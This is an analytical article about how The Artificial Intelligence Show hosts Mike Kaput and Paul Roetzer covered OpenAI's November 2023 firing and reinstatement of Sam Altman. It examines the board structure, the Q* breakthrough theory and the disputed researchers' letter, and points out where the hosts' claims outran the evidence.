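# Mike Kaput's podcast coverage of the November 2023 OpenAI board crisis

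## The podcast, its hosts and the five days at OpenAI

Mike Kaput writes and speaks about artificial intelligence in business and co-hosts The Artificial Intelligence Show, a weekly news podcast, with Paul Roetzer. In late 2023 the show followed a crisis at OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. On Friday 17 November OpenAI's board of directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and late the following Tuesday OpenAI agreed to take him back. On 20 November, while the outcome was still open, Roetzer recorded the show's first episode on the dismissal without Kaput, who was on holiday.

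### The show and its hosts

Kaput is chief content officer of SmarterX, a company that runs events, courses and media about AI, and of its older brand, Marketing AI Institute. He and Roetzer wrote the book *Marketing Artificial Intelligence* (2022), and Marketing AI Institute's *Mike Kaput* credits him with hundreds of articles on AI in marketing. Roetzer founded and runs both organisations. According to SmarterX's *Meet Our Hosts*, he studied journalism at Ohio University and then built a digital marketing agency, which he sold in 2021. Kaput also worked at the agency. Their background is in marketing and publishing, and they followed the OpenAI story closely through the news, with no inside role.

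Their listeners are mostly people who have to decide what to do about AI at work. SmarterX's *The Artificial Intelligence Show* lists business leaders, marketers, technologists and "professionals of all backgrounds" as the intended audience, and Metacast's directory entry, *The Artificial Intelligence Show* (2021), reports more than two million downloads. The podcast was called The Marketing AI Show for its first 82 episodes, so the 2023 episodes about Altman carry that title. The format stayed the same after the name change, and Marketing AI Institute's *Welcome to The Artificial Intelligence Show!* explains that the hosts have covered three big stories and several shorter items in each news episode since number 20.

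Kaput usually opens a topic with a prepared summary and ends on a question, and Roetzer answers at length with what he thinks the news means. Marketing AI Institute's *Massive ChatGPT Reveals at OpenAI Dev Day*, which the two recorded on 6 November 2023, eleven days before Altman's dismissal, is a typical episode. Kaput spent several minutes on what OpenAI had announced at its first developer conference, chiefly "GPTs", versions of ChatGPT that users can customise without writing code. Then he asked Roetzer how big a deal they were. Roetzer thought they would open programming to almost anyone and wipe out some start-ups. Kaput added that GPTs might let the two of them bring the consulting frameworks they had built up over years to far more people. He also hinted at an opinion in his next question, joking that some start-up founders were probably taking their first drink.

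The habit continued in an August 2026 episode from SmarterX. Kaput summarised a change of leadership at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, said that not all of it seemed good, and asked Roetzer to explain it. Roetzer gave a long account of motives and company politics, drawing on interviews, a book and his own earlier predictions.

Kaput's summaries are partly compilations. As a guest in Podbean's *Maximizing Podcast Efficiency with AI*, he said he prepared by curating dozens of links, working through long articles, and using AI tools to summarise material, draft scripts and connect themes. The wording of a sentence he reads on air may therefore come from a newspaper or a language model.

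The company then turns episodes into blog articles. Kaput wrote the one about episode 74, the show's first discussion after Altman's return, for the Marketing AI Institute site. He credits the analysis to Roetzer and quotes him repeatedly, but he connects the quotations in his own words and indicates how seriously readers should take them.

This makes it easy to credit Kaput with more than he said. When he summarises a press report, he shows that he thought it worth passing on, not necessarily that he believed it. Roetzer's interpretations aren't evidence of Kaput's views, even in an article Kaput signed. The evidence for Kaput's own views is limited to his asides, the assumptions in his questions, and the unattributed claims in his signed articles.

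The transcripts should also be read with care, because Descript, an audio-editing program, generates them automatically and Marketing AI Institute posts them unedited, with a notice saying so. In the transcript of the first episode on the firing, *OpenAI Fires Sam Altman*, the OpenAI safety researcher Jan Leike appears as "Yann LeCun", the name of a far better-known scientist at Meta.

### How OpenAI was governed in November 2023

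The board could dismiss Altman without asking any investor because a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business. Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, Elon Musk and others had founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. In April 2018 OpenAI published a charter, a short statement of principles. In it, OpenAI gave its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It also wrote that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is an obligation to act in someone else's interest, and company directors normally owe theirs to the company and its shareholders. Unusually for a business, OpenAI also promised that if another project that shared its values and concern for safety came close to building AGI first, it would stop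 competing with that project and start helping it.

Donations could not pay for the computing power the research needed. In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit, in which investors and employees could earn returns up to a preset limit. The first investors could receive at most 100 times their stake, or $1 billion on a $10 million investment, and anything above the limit belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples in future rounds, but The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say* describes a later rule change that allowed the cap to rise by 20% a year from 2025.

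Investors had almost no power over the company. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the company's obligation to the charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake as a result. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial interest in the company, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology did not cover AGI, and the board had the right to decide when OpenAI had reached it.

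Six people sat on the board at the start of November 2023. Three of them worked at OpenAI:

- Sam Altman, the chief executive
- Greg Brockman, the president, who chaired the board
- Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist

The other three were independent directors, without equity in the company:

- Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora
- Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur
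- Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology

OpenAI's board had eight members in March 2019, five of them from outside the company, but only six by November 2023. Four votes then made a majority, so the three independent directors needed only one insider to join them.

Microsoft, the largest investor, had pledged $13 billion, though Roetzer pointed out on the show that a large part of this was computing time and that Microsoft had yet to hand over much of it. Microsoft had no seat on the board. It also could not vote the directors out, as shareholders in an ordinary company can, Confino (2023) explained in *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*. Karen Brenner of New York University's business school told him that the board could "essentially take decisions unilaterally". But OpenAI's systems ran on Microsoft's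 computers, and Confino called the threat of withholding them a trump card.

OpenAI has since replaced this arrangement. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes the new one, which was announced in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the business, which is now a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and no cap on returns.

### 17 to 22 November 2023

On the night of Thursday 16 November, one of Altman's co-founders texted him asking him to join a video call the next day, according to the timeline in Axios' *OpenAI chaos* (2023). OpenAI reportedly approached Mira Murati, its chief technology officer, that Thursday about taking over as chief executive.

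The call began at around 3 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 17 November. Sutskever had convened it and most of the board attended, CNN (2023) reported. The directors told Altman that he was fired and that the news would soon be public. Within half an hour they told Brockman that he was off the board. He had not known about the meeting, although as chair he would normally have called it. Microsoft learned of the decision about a minute before everyone else.

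The public announcement followed at about 3:30 p.m. OpenAI (2023) stated that the board had concluded after a review that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The company said this had hindered the board's work and that the board no longer had confidence in his ability to lead OpenAI. The announcement gave no example of anything Altman had concealed or misstated. Murati became interim chief executive, and Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner remained as directors.

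According to the announcement, Brockman would also stay on as president and report to the new chief executive. Less than four hours later, shortly after 7 p.m. Eastern, he posted a resignation letter to the staff.

On Saturday 18 November, Microsoft said it was committed to "Mira and their team". Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, told staff in a memo that the board had not removed Altman over malfeasance or the company's financial, business, safety or security practices. By then there were reports that Altman might start a new company and that the board might ask him back. Negotiations between his side and the directors who had removed him began that day, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI brings back Sam Altman as CEO just days after his firing* (2023).

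On **Sunday 19 November**, Altman returned to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, wearing a guest badge. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, reportedly mediated. Altman's reported demands included his reinstatement and a board seat for Microsoft, with a deadline of 5 p.m. Pacific time. Murati, whom the board had appointed interim chief executive, was pushing to rehire Altman and Brockman in different roles. The talks failed, and the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder and former chief executive of the video-streaming service Twitch. She became chief technology officer again.

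Just before midnight on Sunday in California, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research team. It was already 2:53 a.m. on Monday on the east coast, so some accounts date the offer to Sunday and others to Monday.

On **Monday 20 November**, Shear promised to hire an independent investigator to report on the events that led to Altman's dismissal. Hundreds of employees signed an open letter that morning, and by evening more than 700 of roughly 750 had signed. They demanded that every current director resign, that the board appoint two new independent lead directors, and that Altman and Brockman return. They said they would otherwise quit and might follow the two men to Microsoft.

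Murati and Sutskever both signed the letter. Sutskever was still a director, so he was calling for his own resignation. Three days after convening the call, he also said publicly that he deeply regretted his part in Altman's removal. That left the three independents as the only directors who had not disowned the decision.

Microsoft's job offer made the letter's threat that 700 people would resign more credible. Nadella told Bloomberg that anyone who wanted to leave OpenAI should come to Microsoft. The directors still had all the legal powers they had held on Friday, but the company they controlled consisted largely of its researchers and engineers. Vasant Dhar, a data scientist at New York University, told Confino that the board had "basically handed their IP to Microsoft on a platter". Nadella also wanted changes to OpenAI's governance, whichever company Altman ended up working for, saying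 that "surprises are bad".

**Tuesday 21 and Wednesday 22 November.** Talks resumed, and on Tuesday Murati posted a photograph of herself with Altman, Brockman and others at Altman's house, captioned "still working on it…". Just after 10 p.m. in California (early Wednesday on the East Coast), OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return as chief executive. Michigan Public's *OpenAI reinstates Sam Altman as its chief executive* (2023) puts the length of the crisis at five days.

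The agreement also replaced most of the board. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, would chair it, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, would join him. Gordon (2023), in *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO*, noted that D'Angelo was the only member of the old board to keep his seat. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost theirs, and Altman and Brockman did not regain the seats they had held until Friday. Shear, who had been interim chief executive for two days, wrote that he was "deeply pleased" with the result.

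## 20 and 21 November 2023: the first episode, recorded without Kaput

Roetzer started recording at 1:20 p.m. Eastern time on Monday 20 November, about ten hours after Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman were joining Microsoft. He had planned a light episode for Thanksgiving week, in which he and Cathy McPhillips, his chief growth officer, would answer the questions people most often asked them about AI. Instead he talked alone for nearly an hour, so every opinion in the episode is his. Marketing AI Institute released it the same day.

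### Roetzer's method

Roetzer had heard about the firing on Friday, on a plane taxiing for take-off in Chicago. About ten minutes earlier he had posted on LinkedIn about a tweet of 24 October, in which Altman said he expected AI to become superhuman at persuasion well before general intelligence. Roetzer commented that Altman "tends to tweet things he already knows to be true", because he sees technology that the public can't use yet. He quickly added a note to the post so readers wouldn't connect it with the firing. But three days later he interpreted another of Altman's public remarks in the same way and made it the centre of his account.

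Roetzer told listeners that on days like this he was grateful for journalism school, where he had learned to "vet and verify". He keeps a Twitter list of journalists and AI insiders, with alerts on, so he does not have to wait for newspaper articles. He tried to stay off Twitter while he talked and gave the time at several points, so listeners could tell how old his information was. He said he had "zero interest" in joining the speculation, since he knew no more than anyone else, and the board's reasons were still unknown.

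According to Marketing AI Institute's transcript, he had been confident on Friday night that OpenAI's structure and charter would matter whatever the story turned out to be, that AGI would be central to the discussion, and that Microsoft would not let its investment, which he put at $10 billion, "just crash".

He then spent about twenty minutes reading from OpenAI's documents and explaining them. This was probably the most useful part of the episode for people who, as he suspected, did not know that a nonprofit governed the company. Roetzer misread the charter's mention of a "better than even chance" of success within two years, taking it to mean that OpenAI had a timeline for AGI. The phrase comes from OpenAI's promise to help a rival project, and describes how close to AGI the rival would have to be.

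The last document was OpenAI's July 2023 announcement of Superalignment, a team that would work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI wrote that such systems could arrive within the decade, and gave the team four years and a fifth of the computing power the company had secured. Sutskever, who led the team with Jan Leike, was also the board member who had set up the call on which Altman was fired. Roetzer assumed that Sutskever had "raised the red flag", but admitted that he didn't know the details.

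### The AGI exclusion in Microsoft's licence

Roetzer spent time on the passage in OpenAI's June 2023 description of its structure that let the board declare AGI and excluded AGI from Microsoft's licences. He reasoned that if the six directors had privately concluded that GPT-5, which OpenAI was then developing, was AGI, Microsoft's licence would stop at GPT-4.

He stated the terms correctly, and CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft* quotes the same passage. He also didn't exaggerate their commercial importance. Fortune (2025) described OpenAI's power to declare AGI as possible leverage for ending or changing Microsoft's rights, and reported that Microsoft had worried about a premature declaration.

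The GPT-5 example is weaker because the board could hardly have declared an untrained model to be AGI. Altman had told the Financial Times a week earlier that predicting the model's abilities was a "fun guessing game" until OpenAI trained it, and Roetzer read that quotation out a few minutes later in the episode.

There may also have been a contractual obstacle that Roetzer could not have known about. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), cites a December 2024 report on an undisclosed agreement that the two companies made in 2023. Under it, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. OpenAI's revenue over the previous twelve months was $1.3 billion, according to *Last Week's AI Soap Opera*, by the marketing writer Joe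 Pulizzi.

Roetzer did not explain how the clause could have led to the firing, either. The directors did not need to remove Altman to declare AGI, since he had only one vote of six. In April, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement that removed the clause. Under it, Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence through 2032 and receives a share of OpenAI's revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

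### The "veil of ignorance" and the breakthrough hypothesis

Roetzer built his main hypothesis on two things Altman had said that month. In the Financial Times interview, Altman said that Isaac Newton was never going to invent calculus just by reading about geometry or algebra, and neither were OpenAI's models. He said they needed a "missing idea" to produce new knowledge. Roetzer asked listeners to keep this in mind.

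Roetzer then turned to the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in San Francisco, where Altman spoke on 16 November, the day before the board dismissed him. Altman said he had recently been in the room when OpenAI's researchers pushed "the veil of ignorance back and the frontier of discovery forward". Roetzer read the main part of the remark twice. The philosopher John Rawls used "veil of ignorance" for a thought experiment, as Simia's *Sam Altman and the veil of ignorance* points out, but Altman seems to have meant only that OpenAI had learned something new.

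Altman thought AGI required a new idea, and three days after the interview appeared he told an audience that he had just witnessed a discovery. The hypothesis is that OpenAI had found the missing idea, and that the directors, whose first duty was to humanity, concluded that AGI was close and that they had to act. Roetzer did not assert this, but he asked what Altman had seen in the room and whether some milestone had "played a role in the board's thinking and action". He called it the key question of the whole affair and made it the last of his closing thoughts.

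Roetzer left out the opening words of Altman's sentence, which Fortune (2023) reported as "Four times now in the history of OpenAI". The omission makes Altman seem to be describing a unique event, when he was describing the fourth such advance in eight years, and nobody had taken the other three for AGI. O'Sullivan, who covered the summit for the New Zealand Herald, kept "four times now" but dropped the part about the last couple of weeks.

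The rest of Altman's talk does not suggest that he thought AGI had arrived. *What Sam Altman said about AI at a CEO summit* (Mollman, 2023) quotes him calling today's AI tools "not that powerful". O'Sullivan quotes him as saying that AI did not need heavy regulation, "probably not even for the next couple of generations", which would presumably include GPT-5. A chief executive has commercial reasons to say this, and Altman may have been keeping a secret. Still, it's hard to justify treating one sentence as a hint while ignoring the others.

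Roetzer also read out a direct denial, the postscript to a long statement that Shear had posted at about 4 a.m. Eastern that Monday. "The board did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety," Shear (2023) wrote, adding that "their reasoning was completely different from that". (The automatic transcript wrongly has "specific agreement".) He said he had checked the reasons before accepting the job and would not have taken it "without board support for commercializing our awesome models". Roetzer did not comment on the denial and moved on to the employees' revolt.

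Shear's statement is not conclusive. The word "specific" does not rule out a more general worry about safety. He had also spent only a few hours considering the offer, and was about to hire an investigator to find out what had happened. But "completely different" is hard to reconcile with a board that was frightened by a breakthrough, and so is the board's support for selling the models. Casey Newton, in Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, took the statement to rule out a safety explanation.

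Other evidence available that Monday also pointed to a loss of trust. *No "malfeasance" behind Sam Altman's firing, OpenAI memo says* (Axios, 2023) reproduces a staff memo of 18 November in which Lightcap attributed the firing to a "breakdown in communications" between Altman and the board. About eleven hours before Roetzer began recording, Deccan Herald (2023) carried a report on a second memo, in which the board wrote that Altman had "lost the trust of the board of directors" but cited no specific incidents. Roetzer mentioned neither memo.

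His suspicion did have some basis. Silicon UK's *Shear Takes Over As OpenAI Interim Chief, Promises Independent Probe* cites a Bloomberg report, from an unnamed source, that Altman and the board had disagreed about safety, commercialisation and the speed of development. It also cites The Information's report that Sutskever had told staff Altman's behaviour had undermined the board's ability to supervise AI development. That complaint concerns both trust and safety. Roetzer came close to the same idea when he said it was unclear what the board knew about what Altman had seen. If Altman had hidden a breakthrough, that would fit OpenAI's announcement that he had not been candid, but it is hard to see how he could have hidden one from Sutskever, who was both a director and the chief scientist.

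Altman's outside projects fit the announcement more easily than the breakthrough did. Roetzer said that Altman, according to multiple reports, was trying to raise billions of dollars from SoftBank and Middle Eastern investors for a chip company to compete with Nvidia. There were also rumours of a device to rival the iPhone. *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* also lists the chip company among the ventures Altman had backed, along with a fusion-energy firm and a biometric identity service. Roetzer said it was unclear how much the board knew about the chip and device plans. A chief executive can hide fundraising from his directors more easily than he can hide research from his chief scientist, so these plans were at least as good a lead as the breakthrough. Roetzer discussed them in a few sentences and did not return to them.

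Roetzer saw more significance in a line from the employees' letter, which said the directors had told OpenAI's leaders that "allowing the company to be destroyed would be consistent with the mission". He told listeners to let that sink in. If the employees reported it correctly, the directors took the charter very literally. But the statement was about what they were prepared to accept after the firing, and they could have believed it with or without a breakthrough.

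Listeners could easily mistake Roetzer's question for a claim. Pulizzi recommended the episode to his readers and cited Roetzer and a later report in The Information. He then told them that OpenAI had achieved something new in AGI, and that board members and other key people "became so concerned they fired Sam".

### What business listeners heard

Roetzer closed with eight "final thoughts", most of them forecasts. The main one was that OpenAI "as we know it" was likely done. Drawing on a thread by Reed Albergotti, the technology editor of the news site Semafor, he argued that Microsoft controlled the intellectual property, that OpenAI did all its training on Microsoft's computers, and that the staff seemed about to leave for Microsoft as well. Unless "some dramatic twist" happened, he thought, OpenAI would be left as a nonprofit laboratory with "no computing power and no talent".

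He expected OpenAI's customers to be "scrambling like crazy". Many firms had built services on its application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to OpenAI's models, and had to wonder whether it would still work in three days. Companies that had signed up for ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for businesses, had the same problem, as did the people who had just built custom GPTs, possibly millions of them. Two weeks earlier Kaput had talked about using GPTs to share the hosts' own consulting frameworks, so the risk was relevant to the hosts too.

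Roetzer thought rivals stood to gain, and he imagined the phones ringing at Anthropic, Cohere, Google and Amazon. He thought open-source developers, who publish models for others to run and modify, now had their best argument yet against leaving AI to a few closed companies. He expected hundreds of leading researchers to disperse and speed up the race to build the next models, although the shortage of Nvidia's chips would probably limit that race to four or five companies. He also expected the government to react soon and Elon Musk, OpenAI's first funder, to weigh in. He wondered whether employees who still believed in the mission would go to Anthropic, whose co-founder Dario Amodei had left OpenAI over similar concerns.

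A manager could have learned from this that their firm was exposed, but not what to do about it. Roetzer's practical advice was about how to follow the news. He did not suggest arranging a second supplier, testing a competitor's model or keeping copies of what staff had built in ChatGPT. The next day Fortune published an article by Phil Wahba on what OpenAI's customers should do, with "Plan for the risks" in the headline. Roetzer's listeners could have used such advice however the crisis ended, since a firm that relied on one supplier still relied on it after Altman came back.

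Roetzer's main forecast lasted about a day and a half, until OpenAI announced Altman's return. By Pulizzi's account, all the employees stayed. Roetzer had allowed for a "dramatic twist", so he was not entirely wrong. But he talked about the departures as if they were more or less settled, even though he had already read out the letter in which the employees threatened to leave and gave their terms for staying.

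Roetzer's prediction about Shear was more accurate. He said he would not bet on the new chief executive completing his 30-day plan, and Fortune (2023) soon reported that Shear was stepping aside after what Shear called "72 very intense hours of work". Roetzer was also right that Microsoft would protect its investment. On Monday he thought Nadella had done this by hiring Altman and Brockman, in perhaps "one of the greatest coups in business history", but in the end the investment was safe because OpenAI survived.

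### The article of 21 November

On Tuesday 21 November, Marketing AI Institute published an article based on the episode. Kaput often writes these articles, but this one has no byline. The related posts listed under it include a 28 November article by Kaput and the page for episode 73, which is credited to Claire Prudhomme. Neither credit shows who wrote the 21 November article, so that article isn't evidence of what Kaput thought.

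The article organizes Roetzer's analysis more tightly, with a numbered timeline followed by short sections whose headings form a continuous argument. According to the headings, the nonprofit's control of the business "has led to friction", and this "caused, in part, what's happening today". Roetzer had been more careful, saying that listeners could "start to see where there's friction" between OpenAI's rapid growth and its charter, and leaving the link to the firing as a question.

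The writer acknowledges that the board's exact reasons were still unknown, warns that the story was moving fast, and says readers would want Roetzer's analysis "no matter what happens next". But the article gives the forecast that OpenAI was likely done without the exception for a dramatic twist, and it omits the argument about Microsoft's licence. It includes the APEC remark twice, both times without "four times now", and ends on the possible breakthrough. It names Shear as interim chief executive but omits his statement about safety, so someone who read only the article would not have known that he had denied safety was the reason.

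## 28 November to 12 December 2023: Q*, Altman's return and the safety explanation

Kaput returned for episode 74, released on Tuesday 28 November, a week after OpenAI agreed to reinstate Altman. According to the timestamps in Marketing AI Institute's *The Latest Drama at OpenAI*, he and Roetzer spent about nineteen minutes on the story and on Q* (pronounced "Q-star"), an OpenAI research project that the press had revealed over Thanksgiving. This time the article based on the episode, *What Really Happened at OpenAI?*, carried Kaput's byline. It sets out in full the theory that a breakthrough led to Altman's firing, which Roetzer had raised only as a question a week earlier.

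### The case for a breakthrough

Kaput wrote for Marketing AI Institute that the story "may be crazier than you think" and that the firing may have had to do with "a huge, scary AI discovery that OpenAI made this year". He hedged only the connection with the firing and presented the discovery itself as a fact, although a heading a few lines later refers only to a possible breakthrough by OpenAI.

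Kaput's argument starts with Altman's APEC remark about being in the room for a discovery. Others had already made the connection, including Hetzner (2023), who suggested in *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough* that Altman may have been referring to Q*. Like Roetzer, Kaput left out "Four times now", though Reuters, which he cites, had printed the whole sentence. He did, however, call the breakthrough "rare".

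Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) reported, citing two unnamed people, that several researchers had written to the board before Altman's firing to warn of a discovery that they said could threaten humanity. Kaput repeated this without Reuters' qualifications. Reuters had not seen the letter, and the staff who reportedly wrote it did not respond to questions. Reuters' sources described the letter as one item in a longer list of the board's grievances. They also said that Q* could so far do mathematics only at grade-school level.

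Kaput, relying on The Information, said Q* could solve mathematical problems it had not seen before. Solving even easy problems matters because a language model predicts plausible text, and a plausible answer to a sum is often wrong. A model that reliably gets new problems right may be doing something closer to reasoning, and researchers were excited about how far that might go.

Kaput wrote that Sutskever had led both the breakthrough and the effort to fire Altman. Sutskever had worked for years on getting models to solve reasoning problems, and his team's idea was to give a model more time to respond, an approach researchers call test-time computation. Developers do most of the computing for a language model in training, when they adjust billions of internal values until the model predicts text well. The finished model normally produces its answer one fragment of a word at a time and uses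 about the same amount of computing for each fragment, however hard the question is. With test-time computation, the model does extra computing before it gives a final answer. For example, it may write out intermediate steps or produce many attempts from which a second program picks the best. Mathematics suits the method because a program can often check the result.

The article then describes two announcements from July 2023. On 5 July OpenAI introduced the superalignment team under Sutskever and Leike. On 6 July Noam Brown, a researcher known for AI systems that play poker and the negotiation game Diplomacy, announced his move from Meta to OpenAI. He wanted to make his methods "truly general", and thought success might one day bring language models "1,000x better than GPT-4". Roetzer did not think the timing was a coincidence. He argued that Brown would not have left Meta unless OpenAI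 was already working on this kind of reasoning, so the breakthrough had probably come earlier in 2023 and led to the superalignment team.

Roetzer was probably right that OpenAI already had a research programme for Brown to join, but that does not show that OpenAI had made a discovery. Laboratories take weeks or months to hire a senior researcher or set up a team, so announcements a day apart prove little. OpenAI had also given its own reason for the superalignment team in the announcement that Roetzer read out in the first episode.

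Kaput reproduced a post by Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, that supports the same conclusion. LeCun wrote that "pretty much every top lab" was working on planning, so OpenAI's interest in it was not a sign of anything unusual. He began the post by asking people to ignore the "deluge of complete nonsense about Q*". In his own text, Kaput reported LeCun's view that Q* was OpenAI's attempt at planning and his point that OpenAI had hired Brown to work on it, but left out the warning about nonsense.

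Roetzer's dates also fit badly with Altman's remark at APEC in mid-November that the latest discovery had come in the last couple of weeks. If the Q* breakthrough happened before July, Altman was probably talking about something else, and the board waited months before acting. A demonstration of Q* that, according to The Information, had recently circulated within OpenAI and alarmed some safety researchers might explain the delay. Kaput cited the report but didn't raise the problem with the dates.

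The article quotes Roetzer mainly on the technology, and Kaput himself connects the technology to the firing. After Roetzer's comments on Brown and the superalignment team, Kaput added, "And it may have led to Altman's firing." Later he wrote that it sounded possible that Q* had "scared some people at OpenAI". He hedged both statements and may have been paraphrasing Roetzer, whom he credited with the overall analysis, but he published the suggestion in his own words.

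Roetzer thought part of the friction was that Altman and Brockman knew what Q* could do and, rather than stopping it, might have been building some of it into GPT-5. The board complained instead about Altman's candour.

### The disputed letter

The theory depended heavily on the letter, because only the directors, not the worried researchers, could dismiss Altman. Two news outlets had contradicted the Reuters account before Kaput's article appeared. Alex Heath of The Verge reported that the board never received a letter about such a breakthrough, and that OpenAI's research progress played no part in the firing. The blog post *About That OpenAI ‘Breakthrough’* pointed out that he had only one source. On 27 November, Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn’t over just yet* reported that the board "never received any such letter about Q*".

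A third denial came two days after the article. AllSides' *OpenAI Board Never Received Warning Letter About AI Breakthrough* (2023) carries a report from The Messenger in which two people familiar with the board's thinking said the directors received no letter and it was unclear whether anyone had written one. An OpenAI spokesperson also told The Atlantic that researchers' concerns had not prompted the board's decision.

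None of this is conclusive, since most of the people who denied the letter to reporters were anonymous, as were those who had described it to Reuters. One of Reuters' sources said Murati had acknowledged both Q* and a letter in a message to staff, but an OpenAI spokesperson said she had only alerted staff to media stories without commenting on their accuracy. Sutskever was a director, so the board could also have learned about Q* without a letter. Still, there was good reason to doubt the story at the time. A prediction market quoted in *AI #39*, a weekly newsletter, gave it a 29% chance of being substantially true. Kaput did not mention the denials or the doubts.

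Kaput could have made a stronger argument about safety without Q*. Victor, Palazzolo and colleagues, in *Before OpenAI Ousted Altman, Employees Disagreed Over AI ‘Safety’*, reported that staff had been arguing before the firing about whether OpenAI was developing AI safely enough. Some employees had the subject in mind when Sutskever took questions at a company meeting after the firing. Those arguments are evidence of a real disagreement and don't depend on a letter that nobody has produced, though they don't show why the directors acted.

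### What became of Q*

Q* was a real project that turned out to be important. By July 2024 it had a new codename, Strawberry, and in September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons through many steps before answering. Brown helped develop it. In an interview with Sequoia Capital, he and his colleagues presented test-time computation as a new way to improve models, alongside making them bigger and training them on more data. They saw o1 as an important step towards AGI, but stressed that it was not better than people, or even earlier models, at everything.

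Kaput and Roetzer had therefore identified the right technique and one of the right people ten months before OpenAI released the model, which is impressive for two marketing specialists working from press reports and old posts. But this does not make their account of the firing more likely, because a project can be very important to AI research without frightening a board.

The podcast continued to cover the project under its new names. Marketing AI Institute's *The AI Show Episode 106*, from July 2024, has a segment of more than ten minutes on Strawberry. The September episode on o1 opens with a clip about better reasoning leading to reliable agents and, eventually, to "autonomous organizations".

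### Episode 75: Altman returns and Microsoft gets a seat

Kaput and Roetzer recorded Episode 75 of Marketing AI Institute's *The Marketing AI Show* on the morning of Monday 4 December, after OpenAI had formally confirmed Altman's return. Kaput went through the new board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, then read Altman's three priorities: research and safety work, products and customers, and a more diverse board with better governance. The third included an independent review of the firing.

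Kaput also said that Altman, in an interview with The Verge, "repeatedly avoided answering questions" about why the board had fired him. Altman said he was looking forward to learning more from the review and was not ready to talk about his misunderstandings with the old board. Asked about Q*, he had "no particular comment on that unfortunate leak". Roetzer took this as an acknowledgement that Q* existed, which seems right, since the word "leak" implies that the information was real.

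After Altman's return, Murati said the events had nothing to do with AI safety, the technology site BGR reported. Kaput left this out. As one of Altman's senior executives, she was hardly neutral, but she had also been the board's first choice to replace him. Kaput's listeners would have benefited from hearing her statement a week before he told them the opposite.

Kaput's wording in the episode suggests some sympathy for Altman. He said Sutskever "led the coup" against Altman, and "coup" normally means an illegitimate seizure of power. The directors had handled the dismissal badly, but they had the right to dismiss their chief executive. However, the word was common in coverage of the affair, and Roetzer used it too.

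OpenAI had also given Microsoft a non-voting observer seat on its board, which normally allows the holder to attend meetings and read the directors' papers. Kaput thought the crisis "could not have come at a worse time" for Microsoft, which was rolling out its Copilot assistant, and asked whether the company was trying to be "the adult in the room".

Roetzer said he would have been more surprised if Microsoft had not gained some involvement. The company had made what he called a $10 billion bet and could not risk another surprise. He admired how it had come through with almost no bad publicity, and credited it with saying from the start that it supported Altman "no matter what". That is too generous, because Microsoft first committed to "Mira and their team", and Nadella backed Altman publicly only later. Roetzer also thought Nadella had about twenty minutes' warning, but other reports put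 it at about one minute.

An observer seat might not have given Microsoft more warning of Altman's removal. The four directors who removed him voted on a private video call without telling Brockman, the board's chairman, and they could have left out an observer just as easily. Microsoft gave up its observer seat in July 2024.

Roetzer acknowledged that much of this was "inside baseball" and that the average business leader rarely thinks about who sits on a technology supplier's board. He thought a "baseline understanding" was worthwhile in OpenAI's case, partly because of Summers, whom he discussed at length. In April 2023 Summers had said that ChatGPT was "coming for the cognitive class" and would replace much of what doctors do before it changed the work of nurses. Roetzer expected AI to disrupt office and professional work within a few years and thought AI companies had done little to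 prepare for it. He hoped that having a leading economist on the board would make OpenAI do more.

That hope was reasonable, but Summers had joined for a different reason. The New York Times later reported that D'Angelo proposed him to break the deadlock, and that Summers wanted to be sure he could act as a broker. Roetzer had given managers a more immediate reason to care about OpenAI's board in the first episode, which was that a few directors had nearly brought down a company whose products the managers' staff used every day.

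Roetzer doubted that Sutskever had a future at OpenAI, despite Altman's warm words. He wondered whether Sutskever might go to Anthropic or work with his former teacher Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google over worries about AI. Sutskever stayed for about six months. Aaronson, a member of the superalignment team, wrote in *Openness on OpenAI* that both of the team's leaders had resigned and that OpenAI was splitting it up. Sutskever then founded his own company, Safe Superintelligence. In September 2024, Marketing AI Institute's *The AI Show Episode 114* discussed the company's billion-dollar funding round. Roetzer was right that Sutskever would leave and continue to work on safety, but wrong about where he would go.

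### Episode 76: "this was about AI safety"

Kaput gave his clearest verdict on the firing in Marketing AI Institute's *The Marketing AI Show Episode 76*, recorded on 11 December and released the next day. He called the six-minute segment a wrap-up and based it on a long New York Times report from that weekend. He said it sounded as if theories about the firing, "including many of the ones we've discussed" on the podcast, were "broadly correct". After summarising the report, he told listeners that "this was about AI safety" and about competing visions of OpenAI's future and of the danger of its technology.

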